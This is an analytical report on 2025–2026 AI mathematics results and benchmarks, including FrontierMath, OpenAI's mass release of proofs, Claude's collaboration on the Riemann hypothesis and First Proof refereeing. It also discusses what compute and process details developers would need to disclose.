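The Pro model had to give one answer per problem, whereas the ten ordinary runs got credit for a problem if any one of them solved it. The Pro model still solved almost exactly the same problems. Rybin suspects that it merges the work of parallel copies, which it would have to do very well to match the ten runs. It may instead simply think for longer. OpenAI has not disclosed which it does.

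Effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before answering, offer a more direct test of thinking time, but single results are noisy. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected one Tier 4 problem and reran the better models on it. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it, but GPT-5.2 at the higher xhigh setting did not. OpenAI published only GPT-6 Astra's best score across effort settings, so readers can't tell how much the setting mattered.

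MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks explained* probably gives the wrong Tier 4 score for GPT-6 Astra without chain of thought. It lists 98% with reasoning and 83% without, which would mean that written reasoning adds only 15 points. But 83% is also GPT-5.6 Sol's score in OpenAI's table, in the column next to GPT-6 Astra's. Models are improving at answering without written reasoning, though. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of 37 sets of tasks answered this way, compared with four for GPT-5.5. A low effort setting therefore doesn't switch off a model's thinking altogether.

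### Knowledge and shortcuts

GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. The preprint made much of the intended work unnecessary, whereas a human expert who didn't know of it would have had to work through the whole argument. In this case, wide knowledge of the literature replaced long reasoning.

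Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the right answer in two ways on a variant of a public sample problem about stack-sorting, a simple procedure for putting lists in order. The solution depends on a formula published in 2020, which Deep Think did not derive. In some attempts it recalled the formula, though it named the wrong paper. In others it calculated small cases, guessed the pattern and extrapolated. Epoch AI concluded that Deep Think's gains on FrontierMath came mainly from better knowledge and more accurate calculation. It found only a weak link between the model's results and how much creativity the problem writers thought their problems needed.

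A computer makes it much easier to guess an answer from small cases. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems, validly but using numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another problem's author thinks models fail on his problem because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it. If they tried, as he had to in his research, they might notice that it is false. When only the final answer is graded, skipping the proof lowers a model's score only if the shortcut gives a wrong answer.

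### Open Problems and the hypergraph

Epoch AI's later benchmarks use problems that nobody has solved, so a model can't look up the answer. The first was FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems when Epoch AI expanded it in July 2026. A solution has to be something a program can check, such as a graph or an algorithm. The program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form.

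Each model gets four runs per problem, with Python, a command line and web search. Each run is limited to a million output tokens, with compaction as needed. Only the model's output counts toward this limit, so at 50 tokens a second a run can last more than five and a half hours. OpenAI has also bought access to the checking programs, though it did not fund this benchmark. With these programs, a developer can make as many attempts as it likes and check each one immediately.

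The first problem to be solved, in March 2026, was about hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points together with some groups of those points. The goal is to build one with as many points as possible, each in at least one group, so that for any selection of groups, at most n points lie in exactly one selected group. For n = 2, three points a, b and c work with the groups {a, b} and {b, c}. Selecting either group alone gives two such points, and selecting both gives only a and c, because b lies in both groups.

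Will Brian and Paul Larson had found a construction that works for every n and allows 3 points for n = 2, 8 for n = 4 and 20 for n = 8. They suspected that a better one existed, and the task was to beat theirs by a constant factor. According to an earlier version of Epoch AI's page on the problem, Brian guessed that an expert would need one to three months and that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried.

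Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had earlier used GPT-5.2 Pro on Erdős problems, got the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Geby Jaff obtained one shortly afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI's own first test of GPT-5.4 Pro on the benchmark had produced no solutions. If that test included this problem, the difference came from prompting, extra attempts or luck.

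Epoch AI then finished a general scaffold and ran six models in it, four times each. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 2 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (max) | 0 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 of 4 |

The scaffold was the same throughout, so it can't explain why the newer models succeeded and the older ones failed. If all six models had been equally capable, the three newer ones would have produced all five successes only about 2% of the time. This suggests that the difference lies in the models themselves, though newer training may also have taught them to use long runs better. Solving the problem did not require a problem-specific scaffold or a Pro model. The problem was fairly minor by research standards, and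 Epoch AI removed it from the benchmark in July because it fell short of the minimum for mathematical interest.

Later solutions were harder to credit to either people or AI. In August, researchers found a polynomial whose roots have the symmetry group M23. One of them said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear", and Epoch AI first recorded the problem as solved by humans. The next day it provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Three people and Claude had worked on it. By September, Epoch AI had seen enough such cases to add a "human + AI" label for solutions where AI was essential but people directed the work, according to the *FrontierMath* change log.

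### FrontierMath Erdős

The newest benchmark gives a model one long attempt at each problem, and the problems are much harder. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. The model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and it can delegate work to other agents and keep notes.

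That scaffold may matter less than it seems to. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on OEIS Open, a similar benchmark built from conjectures about number sequences, neither the library nor the more elaborate agent improved accuracy over a basic agent with few tools. They kept both in case future models make better use of them.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture when it was accidentally given nearly double the budget. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the program charged it at an older model's lower rates, and its failed attempts really cost about $550 each. The third solution cost $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

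That third conjecture, Problem 1 on Bloom's list, dates from 1931 and was one of Erdős's earliest. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. Powers of two such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős believed that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes.

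Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. These do not count towards the benchmark score, but they show how repeatable the successes were:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
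| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

The 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures solved none of them. Even an average success rate of 2% would almost certainly have led to at least one solution. This fits Rybin's suspicion that a model can solve a few problems fairly reliably and has almost no chance on the others. It is also evidence against the idea that anyone with a strict checker and enough money can work through the list by repeated attempts. Bloom and Adamczewski's first impression is that repeated successes on the same problem did not all use the same argument, with three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of Problem 74 and three among the four proofs of Problem 126.

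These runs are also some of the better public evidence that a single agent can work for a long time. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, the $218 spent on Problem 74 in the benchmark run could have bought at most 4.4 million tokens. Over 15 hours, that averages 81 tokens a second, less than two agents produce at the typical speed. None of the successes in the table could have averaged more than about 120 tokens a second. So although the agent was free to delegate, it can't have run a large team for long. It did not work unaided, however, because it could use Lean to catch its mistakes throughout.

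### Why fixed budgets find fewer solutions

A score of 3% is compatible with AI having settled several famous problems that year, because the announced solutions don't show how many problems were tried. Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator", and Epoch AI built both of its open-problem benchmarks partly to provide that count. Epoch AI describes results like the unit distance disproof as existence proofs, which show that AI can make major contributions to mathematics but not how often it does.

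The benchmark's budget is also much smaller. The $300 allowed per problem buys at most six million tokens from GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI's agents used more than 20,000 times that many on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI could also move its agents to whichever problem looked most promising, whereas the benchmark's budget is the same for every problem. Spending more produced more solutions, but at a higher cost per solution. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or $10,000 each. Extra attempts brought the total to over $220,000 and produced three more, at roughly $67,000 each.

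The requirement to write everything in Lean lowers the rate further. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the unit distance disproof, which made headlines in May, took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. At ten tokens a line, writing that much Lean would cost $600 at GPT-6 Astra's price, twice the benchmark's whole budget. A model that found an equally good disproof could therefore still score zero.

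Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's large release of proofs that month. The conjectures were chosen for their difficulty, and 25% were solved in about two months, compared with 3% in the benchmark run and 7% after all of Epoch AI's extra attempts. All three figures are for the same conjectures, so easier problems can't explain the difference. OpenAI has not published its costs and failed attempts, which would show how much of the difference came from a larger budget.

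## Can one agent with one prompt settle open problems?

The OpenAI release that settled many of those conjectures was also the largest public test of what one agent can do. On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased internal model on GitHub. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

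A month earlier, the company had used 10,000 agents and spent several million dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem. If one agent with a few hours of computing can settle hundreds of open problems, most of those problems don't need so many agents, and the case for long thinking becomes much stronger. But this depends on whether one agent follows only one line of thought.

### How many problems the model solved

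The 372 results amount to 9.3% of the problems posed. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems. The model may have solved others, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

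The three-hour average covers only the problems on which the model made progress. If it spent as long on each of the others, the whole evaluation took 12,000 hours of Pro computing, or 32 hours for each published result and 51 for each full solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours cost $100 to $1,000. Including failures, a full solution would then have cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

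The model doesn't seem to have succeeded mainly because the problems were neglected, an explanation that fit the first AI solutions of Erdős problems better. By Leech and colleagues' count, the release covers 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, on a list ranked by AI models. That is 18%, about twice the success rate on the whole set of 4,000, though the comparison is rough because some of the 90 may be partial results. The model wasn't mainly finding counterexamples either, since they account for only 78 of the 372 results.

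### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the famous problems was the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. An example of a unique game is a large collection of clocks with rules such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". The rules are "unique" because setting either clock in a rule determines the other. If some way of setting the clocks obeys every rule, it is easy to find by setting one clock, using the rules to set the clocks linked to it, and continuing from there.

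A few wrong rules ruin this method, because two routes from one clock to another can then give different times, and it may be impossible to tell which route contains the bad rule. Suppose we know that either some setting obeys 99% of the rules or no setting obeys more than 1%. The conjecture is that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard if the clocks have enough hours on their dials, meaning that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others that most experts believe have none. Twelve hours are too few, because random settings obey a twelfth of the rules on average. The conjecture makes the same claim for 99.9% and 0.1%, and for any other such pair, with a larger dial.

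The conjecture matters because it implies that many known methods are the best possible. For example, suppose you want to divide people into two teams with as many pairs of rivals as possible on opposite teams. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division. Now that the conjecture is proved, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless all those other hard problems have fast methods too.

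To prove the conjecture, the model had to find a way to turn any instance of a known hard problem into a puzzle like the one with the clocks. The Free Press Journal does not name this result among the exceptions to the standard procedure, so it presumably came from one agent with one prompt.

### A strip without zeros

The most celebrated result in the release, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, did not follow the standard procedure. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

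ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers and study its zeros, the values of s where it equals zero. The important ones lie in the vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. Each of these zeros adds a kind of wave to the number of primes up to x. If the zero has real part β, the wave's height is roughly x^β, so the further right the zeros lie, the more irregular the primes can be. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie on the middle line of the strip, where β = 1/2.

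The model's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the middle line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

The 7/8 result limits the relative error in estimating the number of primes more tightly for larger numbers. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard formula misses the count by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Leaving out smaller factors, the Riemann hypothesis would guarantee an error of no more than about a million. The 7/8 result allows an error of 32 billion, nearly as large as the count. But for numbers up to 10^80, it guarantees that the formula is accurate to about one part in 50 million.

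Leech and colleagues report that the number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. OpenAI says that the theorem did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. People also edited the paper for readability. A proof of the Hodge Conjecture for certain geometric objects, called CM abelian varieties, was another exception to the standard procedure. So the release is good evidence that a uniform procedure that uses little computing can solve many open problems, but the theorem, its most famous result, can't count as an example.

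### What one prompt can start

Three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking is an amount of computing that can be arranged in very different ways. Leech and colleagues put it at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. At 50 tokens a second, one copy of a model writes 540,000 tokens in three hours, so their range implies between two and 37 copies working in parallel. This fits Rybin's guess that Pro models run 5 to 100 copies and merge the results. The internal model could also have used the same computing in a single chain of thought, which would have taken between about six hours and nearly five days.

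The Navier–Stokes effort used 6,500 times as many tokens as even the upper end of that range. A single chain of reasoning could have contained at most about 1/8,000 of that effort's text. For a typical October result, a single three-hour chain could have contained between 1/37 and about half of the text. This is strong evidence that most of these problems did not need a large team, but it doesn't show that one copy would have been enough.

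One prompt can also start many agents. To prove a 50-year-old conjecture, OpenAI had earlier prompted a model to delegate to as many as 64 parallel agents. Google's Cogentic, which runs on Gemini 4, is a system of agents that starts from one command. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes six papers that Google attributed to Cogentic in November. One of them improves a 1992 guarantee on how long it takes to split a whole number into its prime factors, and the documentation mentions no human involvement after the opening command. A result produced without human help therefore need not come from a single line of thought. OpenAI says that a single agent produced most of its October results without human help, but an agent whose underlying model runs parallel copies would still fit that description.

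Some of the results also build on one another. One 62-page paper deals with a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof depends on two other new theorems from the same release, and four papers cite the one on the zeta function. If separate runs produced these results, some agents must have started with conclusions that others had reached. The longest chain of reasoning would then span several runs, and the computing used for the last paper would be only part of the computing needed to prove its theorem.

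The prompt seems to have contained few hints. thezvi quotes an instruction that even if a problem is open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". This might stop a model from giving up early, but if OpenAI used the same instruction for all 4,000 problems, it can't have indicated which ones the model could solve.

The release also supports the view that training matters most. Anyone with a ChatGPT Pro subscription could already buy three hours of Pro computing, and many people had tried the public models on famous problems. If the internal model proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a similar amount, it was most likely a better model. OpenAI had started training it on 28 August, and by 21 September it had resolved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. But thezvi quotes a post by Sauers, who says that agents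 running on public models had already solved some of the October problems, so a good arrangement of weaker models was enough for those.

### What mathematicians asked OpenAI to disclose

Much of this uncertainty is about facts that OpenAI could publish. In September the company approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. According to the group's website, they take no payment for the work and have no power over any company's decisions.

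AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. The remaining recommendations, for companies that continue, include publishing results promptly through traditional academic channels and disclosing the model's name, the prompts and the computing costs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

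OpenAI followed this advice in part. It published the number of problems attempted, the average amount of computing used, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. It did not name the model or say how much computing each problem took. Engadget and International Business Times Australia say that OpenAI did not publish its prompts, but Leech and colleagues, writing four days after the release, found prompts for the ten results with summaries. Either way, outsiders can examine the process behind fewer than 3% of the results.

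The ten summaries would be more useful if OpenAI had picked them at random, because readers could estimate how often the model worked in one continuous line and how often it merged several attempts. The summaries are also abridged, so they have the same weakness as the rewritten chain of thought for the unit distance problem.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat claims about solving problems in one go with a single agent "as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results, Engadget reports. This standard is reasonable because readers can check from the text of a proof whether it is correct, but not whether one copy of a model found it or a hundred did. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly, but has not given a date.

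Others object to the release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*. It also pointed out that OpenAI had cited the advisory group's guidance but ignored that group's opening request.

### A mathematician, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

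Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. A person played a much larger part in this proof. On 20 November he released a four-page note and the proof in Lean, which also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

The idea came from function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and mathematicians had proved the hypothesis long before. Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove the hypothesis there by counting points, using a function built to be zero many times over at each one. In the simplest version, the function is a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it has a tenfold zero at every point you want to count, there can be at most 100 points.

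Calculus makes repeated zeros easy to recognise, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in the same sense. The new proof uses theta lifts instead, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that the chain of lifts should have length √X for a sum over the primes up to X, so the primes up to a trillion would need a million lifts. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish his colleagues.

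*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces Alpöge's own account of what he and Claude each did. He says he had them combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified "toy setting", then "guided us to the right situation", where something similar might work for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude far outpaced him. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

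By Gowers's measure, Alpöge supplied the most valuable part of the hint, and Claude supplied the rest of it and most of the long work that followed. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?* reports that Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The comparison seems apt, but there is no way to tell how far Claude would have got alone, because nobody has reported a run in which the same version attempted the hypothesis without Alpöge.

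A timeline that Claude compiled runs from 6 October to 16 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so the main work took about six weeks. Anthropic declined to comment when the proof came out, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. There are no published figures for the number of agents or the computing used. At ten tokens a line, the proof's 17 million lines of Lean come to 170 million tokens. One copy writing nonstop at 50 tokens a second would have needed 39 days to produce them, with no time for discarded drafts or for finding the argument. Many copies therefore probably worked in parallel on the Lean version, unless the model was much faster than usual or programs generated much of the code. This estimate reveals little about how Claude found the key ideas, which may have come from far shorter runs.

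Anthropic has published much more about an earlier attempt. In August it announced a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which it said was a by-product of asking Claude to resolve the hypothesis itself. Anthropic's record of one such session describes a 54-hour conversation between one person and a coordinating copy of Claude. The coordinator did almost no mathematics. It sent written briefs to other copies, each of which saw only its brief and the files it was told to read.

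The coordinator usually included a forecast of the outcome in the briefs. It also required a control case, a function that resembles the zeta function but is known to violate the hypothesis. An argument that also works for that function must contain a mistake. This is an easy way to catch errors without a formal proof checker, and it shows how much a team can depend on the instructions its members give each other.

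The attempt with Alpöge proved the hypothesis, unlike the August one. His guidance is one possible reason, but the later attempt also lasted far longer and may have used a better model. Even the August record has a large gap, because Anthropic's annotated log of one agent's work omits the model's private reasoning and gives only the length of each silent interval. Readers can see how the work was divided but can't follow the thinking within each part.

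Two other results came out on the same day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, proving that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Understanding AI calls this a stronger solution than OpenAI's, which allowed an outside force. Hindustan Times notes that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

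The other was an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. According to Off the Kuff, his former adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, called it credible and without major gaps. If Conrad is right, Masullo came close to the same goal by a completely different route and at a very different speed.

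### The exact cost of multiplying matrices

For its largest results after October, OpenAI published much less information about the process. One result concerns how fast large matrices can be multiplied. The school method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices. The best known exponent had fallen to about 2.371 by 2024, and a paper in the October release lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Many researchers had hoped to approach n². For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is a trillion, n^(9/4) is a billion and n² is 100 million.

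Lower bounds like this are hard to prove because they have to cover every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. The proof works by contradiction, using a task that seems unrelated: checking several separate lists for repeated entries. A circuit can do this by sorting each list and comparing neighbouring entries. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the paper argues that a matrix exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress many of these circuits into one. The compressed circuit would be too small to check the lists, so such an exponent can't exist.

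OpenAI credits an unnamed internal model. GIGAZINE's *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* (2026) quotes the only public clue to how long it took, a post saying the model had been working on the lower bound since the October release. That allows up to seven weeks, although the post doesn't say whether the model worked continuously. One copy writing nonstop for seven weeks would produce about 210 million tokens, nearly 400 times as many as in three hours. The October average is therefore a poor guide to what the hardest results need.

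OpenAI's team may not have followed the model's argument closely. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the paper also contains a new lower bound on the size of circuits that check a list for repeats, a problem open since the early 1970s. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone on the team had noticed the bound's significance, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. If nobody had, the team can't have steered the model towards that step. They could still have chosen among its attempts or told it which broad approach to pursue.

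### Exotic spheres in four dimensions

On 4 December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that there are no exotic spheres in four dimensions. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and the four-dimensional sphere is its counterpart with two more dimensions. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing. A stricter test also rules out corners and creases, so that calculus works throughout. An exotic sphere is the same as an ordinary sphere by the first test but not by the stricter one. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but nobody knew whether any existed in four, as MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) explains.

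The model built infinitely many of them. The main paper uses Khovanov homology, a way of attaching algebraic information to a space, to show that they differ from the ordinary sphere. Two spaces that pass the stricter test must have the same information, and the new spheres don't match the ordinary one. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* reports six papers totaling about 465 pages and a Lean proof that reaches the central conclusion by a different route. Two routes to one theorem suggest a good deal of exploration, but they could have come from one agent that kept going or from several that started separately.

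72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), citing Nature, reports that Alpöge had obtained similar results and decided not to publish them. If he used Claude for this as well, people using two companies' models reached much the same result at about the same time. That would suggest the result depended on what the newest models have in common rather than on some special arrangement at OpenAI.

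### What is known about each result

The table compares these results, and the factoring result from Google's Cogentic, with a typical result from October. "Not reported" means that no public number is known.

| Result | Model | Agents | Elapsed time | Human input | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical October result | Unnamed internal OpenAI model | One, according to OpenAI | Not reported; computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Choice of problem and one prompt | Parallel copies inside the agent; computing for each problem |
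| Riemann hypothesis: all the important zeros lie on the middle line | Claude, version not reported | Not reported | About six weeks | Alpöge chose the approach and steered the early work | Total computing; what Claude could do without him |
| Matrix multiplication: the exponent can't be below 9/4 | Unnamed internal OpenAI model | Not reported | Up to seven weeks | Not reported | Prompts; number of runs; whether the work was continuous |
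| Exotic spheres exist in four dimensions | Unreleased internal OpenAI model | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Nearly everything about the process |
| Factoring whole numbers: a better guarantee on the time it takes | Cogentic, based on Gemini 4 | A system of agents, size not reported | Not reported | One opening command | Total computing; how the agents divided the work |

The row for the Riemann hypothesis shows that a person's guidance still mattered to at least one of the year's best results. The rows for OpenAI's later results don't show whether guidance mattered, because a blank under human input could mean that there was none or that nobody has described it.

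### The disclosures that would settle it

For each result, a developer would need to publish the number of runs on the problem, including failed ones, and the number of copies of the model working at once in each run. It would also need to say when copies could read one another's work, because copies that share work can build a longer chain of reasoning together than any one of them produces. Readers could then use the total output and the length of the longest run to work out how much of the text could have come from a single line of reasoning. The developer could publish all of this without revealing how it trained the model.

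The prompts and any earlier results given to the model matter too. A complete list of them would show, for example, whether the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem started from theorems that other runs had proved. For a collaboration like Alpöge's, the most useful record would be his dated messages to Claude, so that mathematicians could judge who contributed which ideas.

Even complete records couldn't show what would have happened with a different arrangement, so somebody has to run the model again to find out. Replication has already worked once with a public model. In a November study in PNAS, GPT-5.5 Pro reproduced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture on its own in eight attempts, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. But Pro may run parallel copies, so this confirms that the result is repeatable but doesn't show that one chain of thought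 is enough.

OpenAI could find out by running its model twice on each of 50 randomly chosen October problems, once with the standard procedure and once as a single chain with the same total computing. It would need to repeat the standard procedure because some of the original successes must have involved luck. If the single chains solved nearly as many problems, parallel copies would have contributed little. All 100 runs would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, based on Leech and colleagues' estimate.

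## Who catches the errors in a long proof?

Rerunning a model can show whether one chain of thought is enough to find a proof, but a long proof also has to be free of mistakes. A sound proof is due to the model's own reasoning if the model corrects its errors as it works, but partly due to the system around the model if an outside verifier rejects faulty versions.

A long proof needs error correction. Even with one uncorrected error per thousand steps, a 1,000-step proof is sound only 37% of the time. For it to be sound 90% of the time, only about one step in 9,500 can contain an uncorrected error. If a model makes an error every hundred steps, the model or something else has to catch 99% of the errors to reach that rate.

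This arithmetic assumes that errors are random and equally likely at every step. The best public evidence on research proofs comes from First Proof, in which experts read the models' proofs. The serious faults they found follow a different pattern.

### Ten unpublished lemmas

In February 2026, the eleven mathematicians behind First Proof released ten questions, each of which they had already answered with a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most came from lemmas, smaller results that a longer paper depends on. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt and no follow-up. According to The Sociable, models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think gave confident proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. The models' confidence was therefore almost no help in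 telling which proofs were right.

OpenAI tried the questions with a model it was still training, in an effort that its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes as quick and rather messy. The model solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as its training went on. Staff sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked promising. They also asked the model to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, had it go back and forth with ChatGPT for verification, and in some cases picked the best of a few attempts. The staff, the experts or ChatGPT could therefore have caught errors, as well as the model itself.

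Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, first listed six solutions as probably correct, based on expert feedback. After the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians examined the proofs, OpenAI concluded that its solution to Problem 2 was wrong, which left five.

The organisers gave no official marks for this round. They had not set out to grade the answers, and Harvard FAS reports that they found some nearly impossible to check. Google DeepMind's Aletheia did about as well as OpenAI's model. Experts mostly accepted its proofs on six problems. These include Problems 7 and 8, which aren't among OpenAI's five, so the two companies together probably solved at least seven.

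### Thirty referees

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves on ten new problems, and the systems had no human help. Thirty mathematicians refereed the results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each submission carried an animal's name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so the referees didn't know which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning repairs so routine that the referee wouldn't need to see them. In every disagreement the editors describe, the referees still agreed on whether the proof passed.

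In a third round in October, a wrong answer could lose points, to encourage systems to give no answer when they might be wrong. *First Proof* uses "harness" to mean a scaffold, the program around a model. The table combines the second-round results with scores from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), model names from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) and costs from a First Proof press release (2026).

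| Round | System | Main models | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | – | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro, with some use of Google and Anthropic models | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | – | 7 of 10 | $36 |
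| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with Google and Anthropic models | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 | – |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

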